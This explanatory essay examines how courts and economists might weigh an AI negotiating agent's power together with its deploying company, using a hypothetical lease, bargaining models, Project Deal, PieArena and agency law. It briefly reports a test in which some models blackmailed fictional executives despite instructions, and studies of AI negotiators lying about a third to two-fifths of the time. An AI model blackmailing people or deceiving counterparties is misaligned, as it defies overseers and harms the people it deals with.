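# Judging an AI agent's bargaining position together with the company behind it

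## Why does it matter whose power counts when an AI agent negotiates?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal for someone else by taking actions, such as making offers or concluding contracts. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares ordinary language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which plan and act with little supervision. It lists negotiating health insurance plans as one use for agents. Landlords can already buy something similar from EliseAI, a New York company whose platform deals with late rent, maintenance and lease renewals, according to *Less than half of multifamily operators have integrated AI into operations*, an article in the Canadian property publication RENX.

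Courts in many countries treat a bargain between unequal sides differently from a bargain between equals. A judge may strike out a harsh term, or read an unclear one against the side that wrote it, partly because the other side had little choice. For some of these rules, the judge has to know which side was weaker, and an AI agent makes that hard to tell. The agent has no money or rights, and other people decide whether it keeps running. The company behind it may be very powerful, or it may be a small firm that belongs to a powerful one. The judge has to decide whether to count the agent's power, the company's, or both together, and how far up the chain of owners and suppliers to look.

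### The people behind an AI agent

Several people and companies are usually involved with one agent. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, lists the developer of the model, whoever supplies the data, the firm that builds the model into other software, the company that sells the result, and the end user. A shorter list is enough for a negotiation. The developer builds and trains the AI model. The deployer, who may also be the developer, puts the agent to work. The principal is the person or company the agent acts for and whose legal position it can change; in business dealings this is normally the deployer. The counterparty is the other party to the negotiation. A user is anyone who gives the system instructions or talks to it, so a user can be the principal, an employee of the principal or even the counterparty.

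AI companies use the word "principal" differently than lawyers do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts itself, the businesses that build on its service and the end users as its AI's principals. A tenant who chats with a landlord's agent could be an end user, and so a principal, under that definition. In law, the tenant is the counterparty, and the agent owes its efforts to the landlord.

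### The lease example

In a hypothetical example of these roles, a tenant's lease is about to run out, and an AI agent drafts the renewal terms and answers the tenant's questions about them.

| Party | Size | Part in the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | One person | Counterparty |
| AI agent | No assets | Drafts and negotiates the lease |
| Letting company | 40 staff, 10,000 in assets | Deployer and principal |
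| Property group | 600 staff | Owns the letting company outright |
| Developer | Large | Licenses the model; holds no shares in either company |

Suppose one clause requires the tenant to contribute to "necessary works on the building", and another sets a fee of four months' rent for leaving early. The tenant objects to the fee. The agent leaves it in but offers a small rent discount if the tenant signs by Friday, and the tenant does. Six months later, the letting company bills the tenant for a share of a new roof.

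On paper, the tenant dealt with a small firm whose assets were worth less than a new car costs in many places. A judge who looks no further might think the two sides were fairly well matched. The landlord's side looks stronger if the property group's staff and money count as part of it, and stronger still if the developer's model counts too.

### Capability, legal standing and physical control

There are at least three ways to measure how strong an AI agent is, and they give different answers.

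The letting company's agent may be strong when judged by capability, since it can draft a lease in seconds and handle many tenants at once. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which tested AI buyers and sellers bargaining with each other, found that users with less capable agents could lose significant sums against stronger ones. Because both sides were AI agents, the result applies only indirectly to a tenant who negotiates in person, but it suggests that this kind of skill brings financial gains.

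The same agent ranks lowest when judged by legal standing. The Law Commission explains that AI systems have no separate legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. The agent cannot own the rent it secures or owe the tenant a repair, but it can still use the law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines a start-up whose AI agents negotiate a licence, sign a confidentiality agreement and try to litigate if the other side leaks. For now, they would have to rely on the start-up's legal personality to do all this.

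The agent also looks weak because others physically control it. The letting company writes the agent's instructions and can take it out of service, and the developer can end the licence. Developers want to keep this kind of control. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, a summary of the principles on which the company trains its models, lists as its first aim that the models should not undermine human oversight. But the control is imperfect. The Law Commission recounts a developer's test of 16 advanced models in a simulated business, in which some blackmailed fictional executives even after instructions not to.

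An AI agent can be weak relative to the company that controls it while that company is strong relative to everyone else. When a letting company's agent negotiates with a tenant, the agent's lack of legal standing does not weaken the landlord's side, because the lease binds the tenant to the company and the rent goes there. The company's control over the agent does not help the tenant either. It lets the company direct the agent's skill at the tenant, and an agent free to walk away would be a less dependable negotiator for the landlord. Similarly, a rich client is not in a weaker position because their lawyer is poor or because they can dismiss the lawyer. This reasoning assumes that the agent pursues the company's interests, and it does not apply when the agent's opponent is the company that controls it.

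### Rules that protect the weaker party

Bargaining position means what a party can obtain in a negotiation, given its alternatives, information, skill, and ability to wait or commit. A weaker-party rule is a legal rule that helps the side with less bargaining power by voiding a contract term or interpreting it in that side's favour. Two such rules matter most for the lease.

Under the rule of *contra proferentem*, a court reads an ambiguous term against the party that drafted or supplied it. European consumer law has its own version. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 1993/13*, when a term's meaning is in doubt, the reading that favours the consumer should prevail. If "necessary works" could mean either routine repairs or a whole roof, the tenant would hope for the narrower meaning. Under the doctrine of unconscionability, a court can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair bargain, usually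 one made between unequal parties. The tenant might use this doctrine against the fee for leaving early.

Some rules protect people by category, so not every dispute requires comparing the parties' bargaining power. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Unfair Terms* (2023), a digest of its case law, explains that the EU's system for unfair terms is based on the idea that consumers have less bargaining power and knowledge than businesses. A private tenant who rents a home from a professional landlord would usually fall within the protected category without having to prove weakness, whoever owns the landlord.

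If the tenant were a small bakery that trades as a company, it could not claim protection as a consumer. The European Court of Justice held in 2001, in *Cape and Others*, that only natural persons can be consumers under the EU's rules on unfair terms. The bakery would need a rule that depends on the actual strength of the two sides, and under such a rule it matters a good deal whether the landlord has 40 staff or several hundred.

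Actual strength also matters in consumer cases. The preamble to the European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993), which contains those rules, tells judges who assess good faith to consider "the strength of the bargaining positions of the parties". In *Pouvin and Dijoux* (2019) the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an energy company that lent an employee money for a home counted as a business supplier, partly because the company had expertise and human and material resources that the employee lacked. A court that weighs resources and expertise has to decide whose to count. In the lease example the letting company has little of either, the property group has staff, and much of the expertise came with the developer's model.

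### Whose act, who pays, whose power

Lawyers who write about AI agents mostly discuss whose act it is when an agent does something and who must pay for it. Whose power counts is a separate question, but it is easily confused with the other two because all three involve the same companies.

The question of the act is one of attribution, which means treating one party's act or knowledge as another's in law. In this case, the question is whether the letting company made an offer when its agent sent the draft lease. For human agents, courts have long answered such questions with agency law, the rules on when one person can bind another. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national legislation that the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, treats machines similarly. It attributes whatever a machine sends out to a person or company, never to the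 machine itself. Under that approach, the offer is almost certainly the letting company's.

UNCITRAL treats attribution as separate from the question of who pays. Attribution will ordinarily be a preliminary step towards liability, but the model law leaves liability to other rules. Suppose a court awards the tenant 15,000 and the letting company has only 10,000. A company's owners do not normally answer for its debts, so to recover the rest from them, the tenant would have to persuade the court to pierce the veil, an exceptional decision that makes owners answerable for the company's obligations. The tenant might also claim against the developer. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though it can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

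A judge can't learn from either answer how strong the landlord's side was when the tenant signed. Agency law has little to do with size, since an agent binds a corner shop on the same terms as a bank. It also puts the principal in the agent's place, whereas a judge who compares bargaining positions may want to count the agent's skill as well as the company's money. And agency law depends on authority. Under most civil laws in Europe, an act beyond the representative's powers generally does not bind the principal, as Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says “I Agree,” Who's Consenting?* notes, with an exception for apparent authority. If bargaining power also depended on authority, the agent's skill would not count whenever the agent overstepped its instructions, even though the tenant had faced the same pressure.

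Veil-piercing fits badly for a different reason. Courts are strict about it because it takes money from owners who had relied on not being liable. A judge who counts the property group's resources only to decide whether the tenant had a real choice about the exit fee does not make the group pay, though the letting company may lose a clause. A court could therefore sensibly refuse to make the group pay and still count its strength. The developer is neither the principal nor an owner, so both doctrines may not cover it at all. UNCITRAL expressly leaves aside the relationship between the user of a system and the outside firm that provides it.

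There is still a case for borrowing from the rules on who is bound by an agent's actions when judging bargaining power. When it is unclear who stands behind an automated action, UNCITRAL suggests that judges consider, among other things, who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. Those facts are also relevant to bargaining power. It also seems fair that a company which keeps what its agent wins should not disown the skill that won it. But that argument is about fairness between the parties, and it has to be made separately because it does not follow from the rule that the company is bound. It is also unsettled how agency law should apply to AI. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, reports that several scholars want the doctrine changed before anyone applies it to AI agents, and it criticises the debate for relying too heavily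 on common law and neglecting civil, religious and customary law.

### Four arrangements

How far an AI agent's strength should be judged together with a company's depends on who is negotiating with whom. In the lease example, an AI acts for a company against a person. The agent's skill and the company's resources both help the same side, so a combined judgment looks most natural here. How much of the property group and the developer to include remains an open question.

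The tenant may have an agent too. It acts for the tenant, but a company built it, and the tenant may not fully understand or control it. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that widely available consumer agents could compare prices, flag deceptive prices and negotiate for their users. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with more resources might come to dominate others through better agents, but leaves open whether this would be worse than existing inequality. Businesses can also shut consumer agents out. *Consumer Agents* (2026) describes how Amazon and other companies use lawsuits and technical barriers against consumers who shop with AI. Baker McKenzie describes an early case in which a large marketplace won a preliminary order against the developer of an AI browser agent. The court doubted that a customer's permission was enough to let the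 agent in, but the order is on hold pending an appeal. Using a developer's product is therefore not enough reason to treat the tenant as if they had the developer's size.

An AI might also hold its own assets, though this would ordinarily require legal personality, which no AI system has today. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the Law Commission thinks it unclear whether any current system is advanced enough to warrant legal personality, but expects lawmakers to consider the option more often as the technology improves. The commission also observes that different kinds of legal person can have different rights and duties. Today an AI is a tool, but one with its own funds would have something to lose, and its wealth or poverty would be that of a party to the contract.

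In the remaining arrangement, an AI negotiates with its own developer. Some readers of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models see part of such a negotiation in it. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the document as, among other things, an attempt by the company to visibly behave in ways that would earn the model's cooperation, and he adds that this reading does not require the model to be conscious. The company's power can't be counted as part of the AI's here, because the company is the other side. It trains the model, runs it and can switch it off, and the AI can't take the company to court.

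## How much bargaining power does a company gain by acting through an AI agent?

Economists usually judge bargaining power by how much each side gains from a deal. The best-known model is the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It starts from the two disagreement points, meaning what each side has if the talks fail, and counts only what a deal adds to them. As Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, describe it, the solution involves the product of payoffs net of disagreement points:

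(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the values of the deal to the two sides, and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement points. The predicted deal maximizes the product. Nash showed that only this rule meets a short list of conditions, including that two sides in identical positions gain equally and that no other deal would be better for both.

In the lease example, suppose the letting company could re-let the flat for 1,000 a month and so accepts no less. The tenant would pay at most 1,300 to stay. At a rent of r, the company gains r − 1,000 and the tenant gains 1,300 − r. The two gains add up to 300 at any rent, and economists call this total the surplus. The product of the gains is largest when they are equal, at a rent of 1,150, where it is 150 × 150 = 22,500. At a rent of 1,200, it would be 200 × 100 = 20,000.

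Researchers who test AI negotiators use the same quantities. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) subtracts each side's walk-away value from what that side gets, then calculates each side's share of the total surplus. At 1,150, the letting company and the tenant each take half of the surplus.

### What the company brings and what the AI brings

Suppose moving house would cost the tenant the equivalent of 100 a month, so they would now pay up to 1,400 to stay. The surplus grows to 400, and an equal split gives a rent of 1,200. The tenant pays 50 more, although the landlord's side negotiated no better. The tenant's calculated gain still rises from 150 to 200, because the formula compares the deal with a worse alternative. An equal split of the surplus therefore doesn't prove that the two sides were equally strong.

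A better alternative for the company works the same way. If another applicant had offered 1,100 and the tenant's limit were still 1,300, the predicted rent would also be 1,200.

Economists allow for other advantages by giving each side a bargaining weight. The landlord's weight is w, the tenant's is 1 − w, and the formula becomes:

(r − 1,000)^w × (1,300 − r)^(1 − w)

The landlord's share of the surplus then equals its weight. With a weight of 0.8, the landlord takes 240 of the 300, and the rent is 1,240.

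A weight of 0.8 could come from the AI agent's skill or from the company's ability to wait. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns making offers and lose something with every delay. If the offers follow each other quickly and each delay takes four times as large a percentage off the tenant's gain as off the landlord's, the landlord gets about 80% of the surplus. A tenant whose lease is about to run out may well be in that position, even if the landlord's AI agent negotiates badly.

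The agent's speed can also help the company hold out longer. A letting manager who argues with one tenant for a week neglects the others. An AI agent can keep hundreds of conversations open at little expense, so the company loses less by waiting.

Information helps the landlord company most when it can also make a final offer. If the company knows that the tenant's limit is 1,300 and can credibly refuse to negotiate further, it can ask for just under 1,300 and the tenant will still do slightly better by signing. The agent might learn the limit by comparing thousands of past renewals or picking up hints in the tenant's messages, but the refusal has to come from the company, because the company loses a tenant if the offer fails.

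| Change to the lease example | Rent | Where the change comes from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,150 | |
| Moving costs raise the tenant's limit to 1,400 | 1,200 | The tenant's worse alternative |
| Another applicant raises the company's limit to 1,100 | 1,200 | The company's better alternative |
| The landlord's weight is 0.8 | 1,240 | The AI's skill or the company's patience |
| The landlord knows the tenant's limit and makes a final offer | Just under 1,300 | The AI's information and the company's commitment |
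| Moving costs, and a weight of 0.8 | 1,320 | The tenant's worse alternative and the landlord's weight |

Moving costs alone raise the rent by 50 and the higher weight alone raises it by 90, but the last row shows that together they raise it by 170, not 140. The agent's skill raises the rent more when there is more to divide, so a judge who measured the company's hold over the tenant and the agent's skill separately and added the two would underestimate what the tenant faced.

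### An agent with nothing at stake

The agent is not a party in these calculations. It receives no rent if the tenant signs and has no empty flat if the tenant leaves, so it has no disagreement point of its own and its gain is zero at every rent. Including it in Nash's product as a third party would make the product zero at every rent, whether 1,050 or 1,290, so the formula could no longer single one out.

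The agent's separate bargaining position is therefore undefined rather than weak. A weak party accepts a poor deal because its alternative is poor, but the letting company's agent never has to choose between a deal and an alternative of its own. An AI with its own money, or with aims that differ from the company's, might face that choice. An ordinary agent affects the outcome only by changing the company's bargaining weight, information or costs.

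### How a delegate's limits can help

A company can also gain bargaining power from limits on what its agent can do. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that negotiators can gain by restricting their own freedom to make concessions. For example, they can send a delegate with instructions that are hard to change and show those instructions to the other side. Pressing the delegate for concessions is then pointless, because the delegate has no authority to make them.

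Suppose the letting company sets a minimum rent of 1,250 in the agent's software, and the tenant believes that nobody will change it before the lease runs out. The tenant would pay up to 1,300, so signing at 1,250 is better than leaving, even though an equal split would have given 1,150. But if the tenant's real limit is 1,220, the talks fail and the two sides lose a joint surplus of 220.

Schelling also pointed out that a delegate may have its own reasons to be stubborn. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect for later cases. A property group with thousands of tenants has a similar reason never to make an exception, and an AI agent that applies one rule to every tenant makes that policy easier to keep.

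Economists have since studied the idea under the name of *strategic delegation*. How much a principal gains from using a delegate depends largely on whether the other side can see the delegate's contract and whether the principal can go back on it. Michael Katz showed in 1991 that if the other side cannot see the contract, the game has the same possible outcomes as it would without a delegate. An AI agent looks like a poor way to make a commitment, because the tenant normally can't read its instructions and the letting company can rewrite them in minutes. A restriction the developer built into the model might be more convincing, since the letting company cannot lift it, but few tenants could tell it apart from one the company had set.

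A further difficulty with human delegates is that they may not work hard or pass on what they know. Cai and Cont, in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, analysed how a seller should design a contract that both motivates an intermediary and gives the seller an advantage over the buyer. An AI agent earns no commission, so the seller can focus on using the contract to gain that advantage, provided the agent actually pursues the seller's aims.

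A company can gain bargaining power by limiting its AI agent's authority. If the agent is not allowed to lower a tenant's rent, that restriction keeps the rent high, even though the tenant may see the agent as a powerless go-between. A court would therefore be wrong to treat the agent's narrow powers as strengthening the tenant's position.

### Why adding parties does not always add power

In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi described a case in which joining forces makes people worse off. The landlord's side therefore may not get stronger with every company that a court adds to it.

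Three people can share a sum of 1 if they all agree on how to divide it, and otherwise they get nothing. They are equal in every respect, so Nash's formula gives each of them 1/3. If two of them bargain as one, there are now two bargainers, who get 1/2 each. The pair splits its half, so each member gets 1/4, while the third person's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox. In *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, Chae and Heidhues found the same result in a more general model when everyone has to agree, but also showed that forming a coalition can benefit its members in other situations. According to Vidal-Puga's *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (2005), they explain the paradox by saying that people who merge give up several "rights to talk" and keep only one. Vidal-Puga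 changed the rules so that larger coalitions make proposals more often. In the example, the pair would then get 2/3 and lose nothing by merging. In the paper's 2012 version, Vidal-Puga reported that this change removes the paradox for all convex games, in which a newcomer adds at least as much to a large group as to a small one.

Real coalitions also may not behave like single bargainers. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* works through a case in which two players value each extra unit of money less than the one before. Bargaining separately, they get 1/4 each, or 1/2 in total. If they merge and send one representative, their total falls to 1/3. If they instead sign a contract about how to share the proceeds and keep bargaining as individuals, they can raise their total to 2/3, provided the contract makes one of them a tougher negotiator. Imai compares this to hiring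 a tough delegate.

The paradox applies only partly to the lease. Each of the three people in Harsanyi's example could block the deal, and the two who merged gave up one of their vetoes. Neither the developer nor the AI agent has a say over the tenant's rent, so a court that counts them with the letting company takes no one's veto away. The paradox still supports the narrower conclusion that the number of parties on a side is a bad measure of its strength. A court has to find out what each party adds to the side's alternatives, patience, information or skill.

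The property group may add a good deal of bargaining power. Chae and Heidhues found in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* that two players on the same side of two separate markets can increase their power by combining. Their main example is cable operators who negotiate with broadcasters over carrying channels in different areas. A group that owns letting companies in several towns is more like the cable operators than like Harsanyi's pair. It also has many flats, and a landlord with one empty flat in a thousand can wait longer than a landlord whose only flat is empty.

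In another of Vidal-Puga's examples, two players share a sum equally, and then a third, who adds nothing to it, joins one of them. On the usual view the split stays at 1/2, 1/2 and 0. In Vidal-Puga's model the lone player gets 4/12, the player with an ally gets 7/12 and the ally gets 1/12. The economists Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz had earlier compared this kind of advantage to that of a person who says they must check with their spouse, since the other side then has to convince two people. If the landlord's side took 8/12 of the surplus in the lease example, the rent would be 1,200. However, the ally in the model can refuse a deal and takes a share, and an AI agent normally does neither, so the model fits a parent company that has to approve every discount better than it fits the software.

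### Project Deal

Theory shows where an AI agent could make a difference, but not how large that difference would be. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) helps estimate its size because it changed the agent and kept the principal the same.

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office joined a week-long market for their own belongings, with a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the office's chat software without consulting anyone.

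Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and nobody learned which one until after a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

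In the two mixed markets, people with an Opus agent completed about 2.07 more deals than people with a Haiku agent. From the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the mean price, which was about $20 (the median was $12). In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus.

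An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell when Opus, the stronger model, offered it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for deals Opus made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from their Opus market and 11 those from their Haiku market, a difference that could be due to chance. A tenant might also not notice losing out to a better negotiator, in which case complaints would be a poor guide to which side was weaker.

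The employees' instructions made little difference. Some told their agents to bargain hard, and others told them to be nice to colleagues. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. Most of the measurable skill therefore came from the developer's model rather than from the employee.

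These numbers call for caution. The participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues at the same company, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive. Anthropic also sells both models and has an interest in showing that the more expensive one is worth having. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, since it agrees with what *The Automated but Risky Game* found about stronger agents.

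### AI negotiators against people

A tenant who negotiates in person with a company's agent is in a different situation from two people who both use agents. Zhu and colleagues tested the first situation in *PieArena* with students who were finishing a negotiation course at an American business school. In one exercise, the students sold a property to an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and only the price was negotiable. In the 68 sessions analysed, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average and the students took 39.7%.

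If the letting company's agent did as well in the lease example, the rent would be about 1,181. That is 31 above the equal split, which is less than the 50 that moving costs added. It is also well below the 1,240 that a weight of 0.8 would give. The comparison is rough, since a property sale is not a lease, and a tenant without training would probably do worse than the students. Still, it suggests that the company may gain more from the tenant's difficulty in moving than from its agent's skill.

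The result was different in a second exercise, where a recruiter and a candidate negotiated several terms of a job and could both gain by trading concessions. The students had just had extra teaching on that kind of bargaining. GPT-5 took 46.2% of the surplus in 40 sessions, which was not statistically significantly different from an equal split. A lease renewal could resemble either exercise. It is like the property sale if the agent will discuss only the rent, and the letting company decides whether repairs, notice periods and exit fees are also negotiable.

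*PieArena* also offers a clue about whether the deployer or the developer supplies an agent's bargaining skill. Some agents in the study had extra software that tracked the other side's interests and planned each round. This helped weaker models a lot, but with GPT-5 it made no significant difference against the students in the property sale. A deployer may therefore deserve much of the credit for a capable agent if it uses a modest model, but if it uses a top model, it has mostly bought its advantage from the developer.

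Part of an AI agent's bargaining skill is lying. In negotiations between AI models, researchers used other AI models to identify lies and checked the results against human judgments. GPT-5.2 had a lie rate of about 34% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro about 40%, while xAI's Grok 4 got competitive results with about 11%. Rates were often higher when only a price was at stake. For example, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini in its high-effort setting was 6.4% when several issues were negotiated and 46.8% when only price was. Models that lied more than their opponents also took slightly more of the surplus.

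A lie can affect a tenant in the same way as real leverage. If the agent claims that somebody else has offered 1,100 for the flat and the tenant believes it, the rent may rise to 1,200 just as it would if that applicant existed. A court that looked only at the company's actual alternatives would miss this effect.

Agents can also waste the advantages they have. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models negotiate the sale of a house from stronger and weaker positions. The weak buyer had small children, a spouse in a hurry and no other house in view. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini settled at around $225,000 whichever side had the advantage, and as a seller it did poorly even from the stronger position. The model is small and old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a powerful company benefits from its leverage in a negotiation only if its agent uses it.

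*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found a different kind of waste, delay, in a simulated supply chain. Three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.2, reached deals that captured about 92% of the available value, but the cost of delay reduced that to about 67%. The study also warns companies that using a more capable model as buyer does not necessarily get the buyer more, because capability tended to produce balanced outcomes. In Project Deal, by contrast, the stronger model gained as both buyer and seller. The two markets differed in many ways, and a court would be unwise to assume that the side with the better model always had the advantage.

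### Persuasion

An agent can also get a better deal by changing what the other side wants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, persuaders tried to change people's views on political issues. AI systems moved opinions 5.9 percentage points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

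The last experiment involved money, which brings it closer to a negotiation. Each person had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Some people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some talked to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity, and others chatted about something neutral. Compared with the neutral group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

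Speed and volume explain much of the advantage. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. An AI held to the debaters' pace and length did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and people mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A letting company could therefore weaken its own agent considerably by limiting it to short messages at a human pace, and a regulator could in principle require this.

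Most of the AI's effect on opinions wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This is an important limit for political campaigns but matters much less for a contract. The tenant in the lease example only has to be convinced until Friday, and after that the signature binds them even if they change their mind.

None of these studies measured bargaining directly. The participants were volunteers whose only opposing interest was their own opinion or a £1 bonus, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators might do better. They also suggest that persuasive AI could concentrate power in whoever can afford to deploy the best systems or, if everybody has access, in the companies that build them and decide what they will argue for. In the lease example, that power would go to the property group in the first case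 and the developer in the second, not to the company that signs the lease.

### The cost of being seen as an AI

A company may get a worse deal when the other side knows it is dealing with an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a game in which three players divided 12 points and any two could make a deal. The screen labeled each opponent as human or AI, though all were human. In groups with both labels, players shown to the others as AI earned about 18% less.

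Players labeled AI earned less than players labeled human, mainly because they received smaller payoffs within deals. They also took part in fewer final deals (83.5% against 88.2%), which accounted for about 29% of the difference in earnings. When a player labeled human faced one opponent of each kind, the opening offer averaged 3.3 points for the opponent labeled human and 2.4 for the one labeled AI.

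Describing the AI as acting for a person did not clearly narrow the gap, which was £0.148 a round under that description and £0.160 when the instructions described the AI as independent. People therefore seem willing to take more from a person when an AI acts on that person's behalf, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest difference between the two descriptions.

Another experiment found that some people become more careful when they think they are facing a skilled AI. In *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026), 1,033 pairs took part in a 30-round bidding contest. Prices rose when the opponent was labelled human and fell when it was labelled an AI trained to play optimally, whatever the opponent really was. A landlord's agent with a reputation for perfect play might therefore discourage a tenant from pressing for a lower rent, even if the agent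 is mediocre.

The two experiments suggest different answers, and neither involved an ordinary person facing a company over something they needed. Players who make low offers to an "AI" in a game risk a few points, but a tenant who makes a low offer to a landlord's agent risks having to move, and so may be unable to act on any dislike of bargaining with a machine.

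## Whose acts and knowledge are the AI agent's?

In the lease example, the AI agent offers the tenant a discount, sets a deadline and may learn from the tenant's messages that moving would be difficult. The AI has no legal personality, so a court has to treat the offer and the information as somebody else's. When the negotiator is human, courts in common law countries apply agency law. The usual reference for the American rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors. Judges often follow it, although it isn't legislation.

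### How one person acts for another

An agency relationship begins when one person, the principal, shows that they want another to act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees. Without a right of control there is no agency, even if one pays the other. *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, gives the example of *Batzel v. Smith*, a 2003 case in which a woman sued over a message on a website that accused her of owning looted paintings. A company had paid $8,000 to support the site. The judges agreed that the company was not liable for the website operator's conduct, because the sponsorship contract gave it no right to control what the operator published. The company may have expected some benefit from the sponsorship, but that did not make the operator its agent.

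An agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. Instructions always leave gaps, so actual authority includes implied authority to fill them sensibly. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a manager who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although two other services would have charged $100 and $75. The manager never mentioned a price, but the assistant probably had authority to pay it, because a reasonable person in the same position might have done so too.

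People on the other side of a deal usually can't see the agent's instructions. Agency law therefore also recognises apparent authority, which exists when something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison*, a 1917 case that DeMott describes, a record company hired singers for recitals where audiences could compare them with its recordings. The company had told its representative to promise pay only if it depended on each recital's revenue, but the representative promised unconditional pay, which was normal for recitals. The company had to honour the promise because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit. Similarly, if the letting company puts a human negotiator in charge of renewals and secretly forbids discounts, a tenant who accepts an ordinary discount can probably keep it.

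Apparent authority has limits too. In a 2006 case, a man with an email address at a company called Recovery Express ordered scrap railcars and paid with a cheque for over $115,000, which bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express because it had given the man the address. The court held that an email address shows outsiders that its holder has some connection with a company, but not that he may buy railcars for it.

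Who is a party to the contract also depends on what the outsider knows. If a negotiator with authority names their client, the contract is normally between the client and the outsider alone. If the negotiator admits to having a client but does not name them (an unidentified principal), or keeps the client's existence secret (an undisclosed principal), the negotiator becomes a party as well. Desai and Riedl explain that an outsider who doesn't know the principal cannot check whether the principal can pay, and so relies on the agent. The rule also gives human agents a reason to name their clients, but it has no such effect on an AI agent, which cannot be a party to the contract and has no money to lose.

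Finally, agency law treats the principal as knowing what the agent knows, whether or not the agent passed it on, if the information matters to the agent's work for the principal. The Restatement makes exceptions for an agent who acts against the principal and for information that the agent has a duty to someone else to keep secret. If a human negotiator at the letting company learned that the tenant could not move before the summer, the company would count as knowing it, even if nobody else there had heard about it.

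### Software as an instrument

None of this applies directly to an AI agent. According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent under the common law, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". An agent must be a person who can hold rights and owe duties. DeMott compares a program that concludes contracts to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the letting company's software sends the tenant a lease, the company has sent it, just as if a clerk had faxed it.

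For most purposes the instrument rule gives the same result as the rules for a human agent, but it can be harder on the company. An employer may escape liability when an employee abandons the job for a private purpose and injures someone while doing so. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is not comparable to such an employee, even if neither its designer nor its user expected the malfunction. The tenant also doesn't have to show that an instrument had authority.

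The comparison with a fax machine dates from 2006, and it is less convincing for software that plans and bargains. Kolt points out that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology develops. He also notes that the Restatement cites only one article to support its position and none of the earlier scholarship against it. But he reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot legally be agents today, and many of the scholars he cites agree with the Restatement.

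### Legislation on electronic agents

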